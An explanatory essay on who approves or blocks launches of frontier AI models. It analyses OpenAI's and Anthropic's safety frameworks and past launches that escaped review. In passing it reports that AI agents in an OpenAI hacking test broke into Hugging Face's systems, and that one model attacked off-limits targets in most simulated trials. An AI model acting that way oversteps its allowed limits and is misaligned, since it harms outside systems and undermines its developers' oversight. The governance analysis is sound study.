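# Who decides when a powerful AI system is launched: decision rights and coordination failures inside large organisations

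## What does it take to decide a launch?

A launch is any step that exposes more people or computer systems to an AI model. Launches include first use by the company's own staff, testing by a partner firm, a preview for a small group, release to the general public, and the addition of a major new feature to a model already on sale. Large AI companies divide this work among research, product, safety, legal and security teams, overseen by executives and a board, and often involve a partner company. Whether and when a risky system is launched depends on which of them can approve or block it, and on which of them do so in practice.

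One model can involve many separate choices, as with GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released in September 2026. That summer, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skill had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused certain training runs for two weeks, including some of Astra's, resumed smaller work under stricter controls, and restarted a large run only on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In the meantime, it had announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in Astra, and had paused internal activities that fell short of new security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI staff were using the model weeks before customers were. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI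 released it first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers in the following days, with the strongest hacking features only for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would widen the group of testers once it was confident of "the right calibration".

Training does not expose anyone new to a model, so it is not a launch under the definition above. It still belongs in the series because a model that can act on other systems can do damage before it has any customers, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced several decisions at once (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, from Scripps News, reports that the company paused the general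 release of new advanced models, moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and set a 14-day wait before newly trained models may help with research on their successors. A company could adopt any one of these measures without the others.

### Who takes part, and with what power

The people in the chain know different things and are rewarded for different things. The table sketches the usual pattern, and any given company will differ from it somewhere.

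| Participant | Knows best | Usually wants |
|---|---|---|
| Research | How the team built the model, and which results look odd | Credit for the result, and the next training run |
| Product | What customers ask for and when rivals will ship | A date and a feature list that hold |
| Safety | Test results on misuse and misbehaviour, and the gaps in those tests | Time to test, and safeguards before exposure |
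| Security | How an outsider could steal the model, or how the model could get out of its test environment | Tighter access and fewer copies |
| Legal | Contracts, regulation, liability | A record that will stand up later |
| Executives | Money, competitors, the state of the whole company | Growth without a disaster |
| Board | Mostly what the executives put before it | Assurance that somebody has checked |
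| Partner company | Its own customers and systems | Early access and no surprises |

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968), a political scientist's study of how governments decide, uses the aphorism "Where you stand depends on where you sit" to say that people's views on a decision depend on their jobs. Allison adds that people also bring their own temperament and old commitments to a post, so the job predicts much, but not all, of what they will argue for.

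A decision right is the recognised power to approve, block, delay or change a launch. Several people can each hold part of it. A scheme in the Harvard Business Review separates five roles: those who recommend a course of action, those who must agree before it can go forward, those who give input, the one who decides, and those who carry it out. A safety team has a veto if its agreement is required, but not if it only gives input. In either case, the company can truthfully say that its safety team "took part in the decision".

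A release review is a check that a system must pass before launch, with a named reviewer and a defined scope. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Somebody has to accept it before the go/no-go decision, the final choice to proceed or hold. OpenAI's post on Astra contains such an acceptance, stating that "we believe" the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it attaches no person's name to that belief. Companies' frontier safety frameworks, their written rules for these decisions, vary in how fully they specify who accepts the risk.

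### Authority on paper and in fact

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority goes to whoever has the information.

Their model has a boss, a subordinate and a set of possible projects that look alike until someone studies them. The boss has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability e. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because she expects some gain from it and choosing one without information might turn out far worse. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

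Suppose the boss is a chief executive, the subordinate is a team proposing a launch, E is 0.2 and e is 0.9. The executive has formal authority in every case but has real authority, and so makes the decision, in 20% of them. The team in effect decides in 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8% (0.8 × 0.1), nobody knows enough to propose anything.

How much she loses by this depends on how often the two sides want the same thing. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that the same project is best for both. If her preferred project is worth B to her, her expected gain, before subtracting her own effort, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. With α at 0.7, an invented figure like the others, this comes to about 0.70B. She signs a proposal that she would have replaced had she studied it in roughly 22% of cases (0.72 × 0.3). Both sides are informed in 18% of cases and disagree in 30% of those,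 so she openly overrules the team only about one time in twenty, and an outsider who counted vetoes would conclude that the two sides nearly always agreed.

Aghion and Tirole show that subordinates gain real authority when their boss is overloaded, because she studies each proposal less. They also gain it when she is in a hurry. The shorter a product's life on the market, the greater the loss from delay relative to what an investigation might find, and if that life is short enough, she approves the product without investigating. Having several superiors can increase or reduce a subordinate's authority, since he may play them off against one another or have his proposal vetoed by one of them. More checking by the boss weakens the subordinate's incentive to investigate, so the paper doesn't imply that bosses should check everything. His reward for effort is proportional to 1 − E, the chance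 that nobody replaces his proposal. If an executive raises E from 0.2 to 0.6, that reward halves, and she should expect the team to find out less.

The model also explains why a team might keep quiet. Suppose the team has early information that would make the executive's own investigation easier. Sharing it makes her more likely to make the decision herself. The team gains from sharing only if the share of its benefit that it expects to keep under her choice exceeds e, the probability that it would have had an informed proposal of its own. If e is 0.9, the team must expect to keep more than 90% of its benefit, a demanding condition that can fail even when everyone is honest.

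In the paper's basic model, the uninformed boss approves proposals because even the project her subordinate prefers for selfish reasons does her no harm. A footnote gives an exception that matters more for AI than for most products. If one of the likely projects would cause a loss, she can refuse to sign until the subordinate produces evidence that rules it out. A release review is an attempt to do this, but it works only with what the paper calls hard information, which the other party can verify. For example, in OpenAI's simulated version of the hacking test, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went after off-limits targets in 56% of trials and Astra in none. An executive can have someone rerun the test, but she must largely rely on the people who built and tested Astra to judge whether it would behave as well outside the test. Information can also arrive too late. According to Fortune, OpenAI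 did not learn of the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened.

### Three explanations of the same decision

A launch involves far more people than a model with one boss and one subordinate. Allison used the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 to compare three ways of explaining what a large organisation does. He asks the reader to imagine watching a chess game on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. The viewer would assume that a single player was following a plan. After several games, the viewer might suspect a loose alliance of units, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or a group of players with different aims who bargain over every move.

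People usually assume that a company decides as a single player, and company announcements nearly always present decisions this way. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that when OpenAI held back its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". That may well be the full explanation, but the statement alone is weak evidence because a company can easily supply a fitting reason afterwards. Better evidence would be a record, written before the decision, that compares real alternatives against a stated standard, together with a decision that changed when the test results did.

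The air strike that President Kennedy wanted during the Cuban missile crisis illustrates the routine-driven explanation. He asked for a "surgical" attack on the missile sites. The Air Force already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro, and its estimators proposed a massive bombardment instead. They had dismissed the smaller strike because the missiles were classed as "mobile". Civilian experts found the following week that moving them took six days, by which time Kennedy had chosen the blockade. He made the formal choice, but other people's procedures had determined his options. In a launch, signs that routines were shaping the decision would be a set of tests fixed before anyone knew what the model could do, a review that takes the same two weeks whatever it finds, or a go/no-go meeting with no option to release the model without the dangerous feature because no team had prepared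 that version.

Bargaining leaves different traces. The participants' positions follow their jobs, concessions on one matter buy support on another, and the launch goes ahead on terms that no one proposed. Allison notes two features of bargaining that ought to worry anyone who relies on safety reviewers. Deadlines force issues on very busy people, and a player who is unsure of his recommendation loses to others who are sure. An honest safety assessment often expresses uncertainty, which puts it at a disadvantage against a product team's definite launch date. Documents tend to conceal bargaining, so the evidence has to come from many participants soon after the event, because each of them saw only a small part. For AI companies, that means relying on testimony and press interviews, despite their gaps and the grudges behind some of them.

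All three explanations can be partly true of the same launch. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the 1999 edition of the book in which Allison set them out, Bernstein contends that the book does not explain the missile crisis. The explanations have a more modest use for launches, which is to help an investigator know what to look for before blaming one person or inferring a deliberate plan.

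### When nobody chose the outcome

Allison writes that "action does not presuppose intention", meaning that an organisation can do something none of its members wanted. A coordination failure is a harmful outcome that arises when parts of an organisation act separately on their own information and incentives, and that none of them would have chosen with full information. On 4 October 1962 American officials decided to send a spy plane over western Cuba, where they had good reason to suspect missiles, but the successful flight did not take place until 14 October. In the meantime, the State Department pressed for less risky methods while the Air Force and the CIA disputed whose pilot should fly. Each was defending something legitimate, and presumably none wanted the President to wait ten days.

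People often use "coordination failure" to describe two other things. One is a deliberate override, in which a person with authority knows the risk and goes ahead anyway. The other is an honest misjudgement, in which people share what they know, weigh it in good faith and get it wrong. A decision is a coordination failure if it would have changed had everyone known everything that anyone knew. Better channels might have prevented such a failure, but they would not prevent an override, because the decider already had the information and discounted it. An override calls for a different decider or someone with the power to refuse, and a misjudgement calls for better tests.

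Real cases can be hard to classify as either misjudgements or coordination failures. On 19 September 1962 American intelligence chiefs approved an estimate that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. An agent had seen the rear of one a week earlier, but his report reached CIA headquarters two days after the meeting. Allison defends the estimate as reasonable given the evidence its writers had, and he points out that faster reporting would have endangered the agents. The men at the meeting made a misjudgement, but it looks closer to a coordination failure when the intelligence services are considered as a whole. Accounts of AI launches may also overstate coordination failures, because people find it more comfortable to say afterwards that nobody told them than to admit that they knew.

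### Two ways to get it wrong

A launch process can err by releasing a dangerous system or by holding back a harmless one. With tests of a given quality, reducing one kind of error increases the other, and only better information reduces both. Suppose that 10 of 100 proposed launches are too dangerous to go ahead. A lenient review might stop 6 of the 10 dangerous launches and 5 of the 90 harmless ones, while a strict review using the same tests might stop 9 of the 10 and 30 of the 90. The strict review prevents three more dangerous releases but needlessly delays 25 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a dangerous release would be.

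Holding a launch has drawbacks, and not all of them are commercial. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of "costly delays" when he announced the November pause. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he also argued six weeks is a substantial concession, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He maintains that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, and OpenAI concedes that Astra's extra checks will sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but one day's trading is weak evidence of what a longer hold would cost.

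A needless delay is easier to reverse than a dangerous release, but the company notices it sooner and bears more of the loss. A company can end a mistaken hold the following week, but it cannot undo a break-in that a released system made possible, or take back what an attacker has learned. Companies release in stages partly for this reason, since a mistake with fifty testers does less harm than one with millions of users. But a needless delay shows up at once in the product team's missed date and the quarter's revenue, while a dangerous release may go unnoticed for months, or cause no harm by luck and be mistaken for good judgement. Much of the harm from a dangerous release falls on people outside the company.

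## Who has the final say on paper at the AI companies?

Under OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or anyone the chief executive designates has the final say on launching a dangerous model, unless the board overturns the decision. A committee of the company's own leaders advises. Anthropic requires more approvals in at least one kind of case. Its board and a separate body of trustees must both approve when the company justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other companies' models already pose.

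OpenAI is rewriting its framework. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" it, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the work had begun. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for the safety documents it wants before a training run continues. OpenAI's September post on Astra linked to the April 2025 version of its existing framework, so that version remains the best guide to who decides.

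### From test results to a recommendation

The Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could cause it: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and automating AI research. Each has a High threshold and a Critical one. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before launch, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

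Suppose that OpenAI has trained a model that might be able to carry out an entire cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target, which would put it at High. Someone must decide whether the framework covers it. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company, and AI agents that only staff will use if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. It also covers significant new features that make the existing safety reports out of date, and minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. In doubtful cases the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, makes what the framework calls "the final determination". OpenAI does not say who must bring a doubtful case to the group, so the group's power depends on someone noticing the doubt and raising it.

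Staff then run automated tests, with the scores that would signal danger fixed in advance. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they test a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools available. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as trials by outside experts. It weighs the scores together with the quality of the tests and any other evidence.

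If the hacking model has crossed the threshold, the group needs a Safeguards Report as well, which lists the ways the launch could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group may recommend the launch or ask for more evidence. It may also find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a different kind of launch, such as one limited to vetted security firms. The group also considers what other developers have released when it judges the risk, and OpenAI may in some circumstances lower its safeguards if a rival launches a comparable model without them.

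OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible, since reviewers might otherwise demand too much, but it also means that disruption counts against a recommendation before they have seen any evidence. The list of possible findings does not include "do not launch", although the group could prevent a launch by repeatedly finding the safeguards inadequate, provided the chief executive accepted its findings.

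### What the chief executive may do with the advice

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 version, promised clearer guidance on how the company would govern these decisions. Most of that guidance is in the framework's one-page Appendix B. Every recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or a designee. Leadership makes all final decisions, including the go/no-go decision, and accepts any residual risk. It can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster", meaning hold up a decision by withholding its advice. Under the Harvard Business Review scheme, the group has the role of recommending, and its agreement is not required.

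This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise elsewhere in the framework not to deploy a model at High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Suppose the group finds that they do not, and the chief executive launches anyway. OpenAI could argue that it has kept the promise, because the power to make all final decisions includes the power to judge whether the risk is low enough. The promise would then bind the company only as far as its chief executive thinks it does. The framework could also mean that the chief executive may choose among safe launches but may not overrule a finding that a launch is unsafe. It does not specify which reading is right, and it contains no numerical limit on acceptable risk that would make the dispute easier to resolve.

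Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and may be reappointed, which OpenAI says combines continuity with fresh perspectives. The chair makes the final decision when the group needs one, so a majority of members cannot necessarily outvote the chair. A member who advises against a launch in March may need the person who wanted it to reappoint them in June. Many companies fill their internal committees this way, and members will not necessarily soften their advice. An executive who wants honest warnings has good reason to appoint people who give them. But the arrangement relies on the executive wanting such warnings, and the framework does not reserve seats for particular departments or restrict the removal of members mid-term.

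The group may still have considerable real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense. Its members have read the reports, the chief executive may not have, and if leadership nearly always accepts the group's recommendations, the group in effect decides. Appendix B describes only formal authority. To judge the group's influence, an outsider would need to know how often leadership has departed from its advice. OpenAI does not commit to publishing that, though it does promise to publish its reasons for major launches. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive material. They could therefore find out that the chief executive had overruled the group, while a customer or journalist would normally have to rely on a leak.

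The board sits above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes", may review decisions and may require reports from leadership. The board may also reverse a decision or impose a different course. On paper, this is the strongest power in the arrangement and the only one that can overrule the chief executive. But Appendix B does not require leadership to notify the committee before a launch, wait for its answer, or report that it has rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The board may therefore learn of a disputed launch only after general release, when it can no longer veto the launch and can only withdraw the model.

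### When a model reached the Critical level

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that none of its models had reached the Critical level and that it expected to update the framework before any did. If a model had Critical hacking ability, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 started a dispute over whether OpenAI had already reached that point. A lawyer at Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the internal model responsible looked "awfully like" one that met the Critical definition for hacking, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading of the framework supported this. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's specific questions.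 On 1 September OpenAI named Astra, a different model, as its first at the Critical level.

It is unclear whether OpenAI obeyed its own instruction to halt. The company can fairly say that by mid-August it had specified stronger safeguards and stopped the Astra work that lacked them. But a critic could reasonably argue that development had not halted, because other work on Astra continued, and that OpenAI was writing the Critical standard while deciding whether it had met that standard. The framework gives no outside body the power to settle such a disagreement. OpenAI sets the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

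Under one of the rules that OpenAI adopted that August, its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Appendix B sets no such default or deadline for a launch on which the reviewers and the chief executive disagree.

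OpenAI's newer account of the process, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. It tightens the process by requiring a safety review before a model advances a stage. The resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from the board committee. The word "may" makes it unclear how many of them the group will see.

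### A second OpenAI framework for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it intends to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach, and refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for detail on who approves a launch (OpenAI, 2026).

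The newer framework does add a company to the chain, OpenAI Ireland Limited, which is the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the code there. Its board of directors oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", but OpenAI does not say what the directors can do in this role. They may well be able to refuse a European launch under ordinary company law. However, the framework has no procedure for refusing one, and no rule for what happens if they object after the chief executive in California has approved it.

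The two frameworks also cover different harms. The newer one includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It also includes harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to sway an election, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Appendix B assigns the Safety Advisory Group to launches within the scope of the Preparedness Framework, so the two documents do not make clear whether the group must review a new feature whose main danger is manipulation. The newer framework requires the residual risk to be acceptable and states that a model meeting this test "may be approved", but does not name who approves it.

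The 2026 framework improves on the older one in one respect. It requires OpenAI to write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. For the hacking model, one such condition might be the discovery of a reliable way around its refusals. A later reviewer, or a board considering a reversal, could then compare the written justification with what happened.

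### Anthropic's board and trustees

Anthropic has changed its rules more often. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between 24 February and 26 May 2026, when version 3.3 took effect. In the second generation of the policy, Anthropic committed to maintaining a Responsible Scaling Officer to help put the rules into practice. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, introduced Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the danger from its models and explains its decisions to continue developing and deploying them.

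The rule that most limits Anthropic's management concerns marginal risk, the company's term for the danger its model adds to the danger already posed by everyone else's. A company could judge the total risk unacceptably high and still go ahead because stopping alone would barely reduce it. When a decision to proceed rests partly on that argument, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. The extra approval is most useful here because every competitor can make the same argument at once.

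*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company's original description of the Trust, which provided for five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. The arrangements were meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company, and the Trust was to elect a majority of the board within four years. The trustees would then have chosen most of the people to whom Anthropic's chief executive answers, whereas OpenAI's chief executive appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group.

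Version 3.2, from April 2026, added to the Trust's powers. The Trust may request an outside review of a Risk Report, it approves Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. The approval power closes a common loophole, in which a company picks an independent reviewer it expects to be sympathetic. But these are powers to inspect, and a critical review does not by itself stop a launch. Risk Reports also cover the company's deployed models together, so an outside review may arrive when those models already have millions of users. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, describes the review that comes before a model's internal use and includes Claude's assessment of part of the report's own argument. Claude may well catch errors, but it cannot serve as an independent check because it is the company's product.

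Critics think Anthropic has weakened its rules elsewhere. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays two complaints from Nathan Calvin: that version 3 abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it could not give adequate assurance about risk, and that a separate compliance framework contains no binding rules on internal deployment. Dario Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticism with a list of decisions that had involved sacrifices by the company, including the delay of its Mythos model. Version 3.1 also made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, and the November pause proved that it can, but neither restores the duty to stop that Calvin says the company gave up.

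The table shows how OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules divide authority over several decisions. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which the table doesn't cover, may divide it differently.

| Decision | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse it | Who appoints the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: launch of a covered model | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board | Chief executive or designee |
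| OpenAI: whether a doubtful case is covered | No separate step | Safety Advisory Group | No specific rule | Chief executive or designee |
| OpenAI: change to the Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board | Chief executive or designee |
| Anthropic: going ahead partly on marginal risk | Company, through its reasoning on risk | Approval of both the board and the Trust required | No specific rule in the published summaries | Company picks outside reviewers of Risk Reports; the Trust approves them |

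### Judgement, and the power to change the rules

At both companies much depends on who interprets the evidence, because the tests often give no clear answer. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. These are cautious ways to handle doubt, but each company still decides how much doubt calls for such caution.

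The companies can also change the thresholds and procedures. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews any proposed change to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which goes to the chief executive as it would for a launch. The legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework and decides which are required. OpenAI publishes its reasons for material changes within 30 days and presents the changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", but does not say that either body must consent.

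Anthropic provided a small example in 2024, when it reviewed its compliance with the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The company said the delay had produced better tests and posed minimal risk, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing a lapse that nobody outside would have noticed. But Anthropic itself judged the lapse harmless and changed the deadline. California and the EU now require companies to publish their frameworks, which makes quiet changes harder, but the companies still decide most of the content.

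OpenAI's decision rules omit several matters. Appendix B sets no minimum time for the Safety Advisory Group to study a report and has no provision for recording a member's dissent. It gives partner companies no role, even though they may be the ones offering the model to users. If evidence emerges after a launch that the safeguards are failing, OpenAI commits to checking the evidence and reviewing the safeguards, but it names nobody to withdraw the model in the meantime. Presumably that falls to the chief executive too, which leaves it unclear who could act if the chief executive were unavailable.

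### For and against a single decider

The best argument for giving one person the final say is that somebody has to weigh considerations that no specialist sees together. A security team can estimate the chance of theft and a safety team the chance of misuse, but neither can say whether a month's delay is worth the reduction in risk. If several committees must all agree, each can assume that another has looked hardest and can blame the others after an accident, which a single decision-maker can't do. One person can also stop a launch at once. The clause that lets OpenAI's chief executive act without the Safety Advisory Group allows an emergency halt as well as a hasty release, and Appendix B includes a fast track for risks that develop too quickly for the usual procedure.

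Accountability of this kind works only if people can find out who decided. OpenAI's rules allow the chief executive to delegate the decision, do not restrict who may receive it, and do not require the company to publish that person's name. Whether the decision went to a head of safety or a head of product would matter a great deal.

The more serious objection is that one person holds so many powers. Chief executives normally make the final decision on a product and appoint the committee that advises on it. At OpenAI the chief executive may also decide without that committee, accept the remaining risk on behalf of people outside the company, and approve changes to the rules that govern the whole process. Only the board has authority over the chief executive, and it relies heavily on the chief executive for information. This arrangement would work well under an honest and careful executive,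 but a safety framework also has to work under one who is dishonest or careless, or who is careful but overworked and three weeks behind a competitor.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that reviewers with a veto have the opposite bias, since they take the blame for a disaster and lose little from a needless delay. That is a good reason to leave the final decision to someone who considers both risks, but a weaker reason to let that person skip the reviewers. OpenAI could keep a single decider, require the group's advice before approving a launch but not before rejecting one, and notify the board before any launch that goes against the advice. A fixed deadline for the group's answer would prevent the stalling that the company worries about.

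## How can a system go live without passing the review meant for it?

A release review can only stop a system that reaches the reviewers. Staff may class a launch as outside the review's scope, a partner company may put the system in front of users first, or engineers may change it after the reviewers approve it. Nobody has to defy a reviewer in any of these cases, and the people involved may believe they followed the rules.

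OpenAI's best-known examples date from 2022 and 2023, before its present Safety Advisory Group took over this kind of review. At the time, OpenAI shared a committee called the Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main investor and commercial partner, which was building OpenAI's models into its Bing search engine. The committee was meant to review risky releases before launch and was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Some of the evidence is sworn testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. The rest comes from interviews, books and press reports, whose sources were not cross-examined.

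### The directors and ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance and that it learned of the release from Twitter. Altman said publicly that he strongly disagreed with her recollection of events. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, cited an outside law firm's review, which had found that the old board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Taylor did not say whether the old board had known about ChatGPT before its release.

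Even if Toner is right, the executives may not have broken a rule. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a "research preview", and outside developers could already use closely related models. An executive who thought a launch meant releasing a new model could have seen little to report. But more than a million people signed up within five days, and a director who cared about how many people a system reached would have wanted to know about the launch beforehand.

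A safety review also doesn't ensure that the board is told about a launch. A committee could have properly cleared ChatGPT, and the directors could still have read about the launch online.

### Microsoft's test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had cleared it. OpenAI did not announce the model until March 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the tests had involved any OpenAI model, but the company later confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4 without the board reviewing them first.

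Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the Indian deployment by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the deployment as one of the "red flags" that led the directors to dismiss Altman briefly in 2023.

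A partner can easily launch first because it has access to the model, its own users, and staff who routinely run experiments. Search companies constantly test changes on small shares of their traffic, so a Bing engineer might have seen the Indian test as routine. For OpenAI, it was the first time members of the public had used its most capable model. A joint committee doesn't necessarily prevent a launch without review, because each company can assume that the other has asked for approval. Microsoft's change of story suggests that its spokesman may not have known what the company had tested.

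It is less clear whether the missing review changed the outcome. Kokotajlo said that the safety board did nothing to stop Microsoft's wider release after learning of the test. If so, the board might well have approved the test had Microsoft asked, and the episode would not be a coordination failure in the strict sense. The reviewers still lost the chance to set conditions, such as a cap on the number of users or a channel for reporting strange answers. The case for a longer review of the full release was also weaker once the test had run without a visible disaster.

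### Features that lacked approval

Hagey describes another incident from the same winter, when Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

This is a press account of a private exchange, and it fits more than one explanation. Altman may have misled the directors, or he may have heard that GPT-4 had been through the safety board and assumed this covered everything in it. That mistake is easy to make when an approval names a model but doesn't list what the reviewers examined. A model that can only answer questions poses different dangers from the same model when it can act on a user's behalf, so approval of one is weak evidence that the other is safe. Toner caught the discrepancy with a single request for documents, but a board cannot rely on a director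 thinking to make one.

Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, were among the witnesses at the trial, Fortune (2026) reported. Toner testified to a pattern of poor candour, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Her testimony repeats the directors' general complaint under oath, but it is weaker evidence about any particular launch than a dated approval record would be.

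Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos of complaints about Altman compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, and Dario Amodei. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker, called the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever and Amodei have since founded rival companies, which gives them a reason to think badly of Altman, but they wrote down their complaints before Musk sued.

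Altman replied to the investigation in a blog post on 11 April 2026. He acknowledged mistakes, including avoiding conflict during the 2023 dispute with the board, according to AI Directory. TechCrunch reports that Sutskever and other employees had complained about his conflict-averse management. Avoiding conflict could lead to unreviewed launches even if nobody plans to evade review. A chief executive who dislikes disappointing people may let the product team believe it has clearance while the safety team still expects a review.

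### The exemption that Murati checked

In a recorded deposition shown to jurors on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new GPT model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No", according to a report from The Verge carried by Techyes (2026).

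Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel in 2021. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as saying that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing". After hearing from Kwon, she sent the model through the review.

Murati's testimony is good evidence that the two men told her different things, but weaker evidence that Altman knew his version was wrong. He might have misunderstood a lawyer's tentative remark or remembered advice about an earlier model. Futurism's *Under Oath* points out that she spoke under threat of perjury, but she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. Field (2026) judged in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that her documents "mostly confuse her own story". Still, she doesn't seem to have set out to destroy Altman. She described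 her criticism as "completely management related", and she had supported his return in 2023 because she believed OpenAI might fall apart without him.

OpenAI's general answer was that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor of his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Its lawyers also got Rosie Campbell, a former employee, to concede that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, TechCrunch reported. Both points could be true whether or not the legal department had exempted the model.

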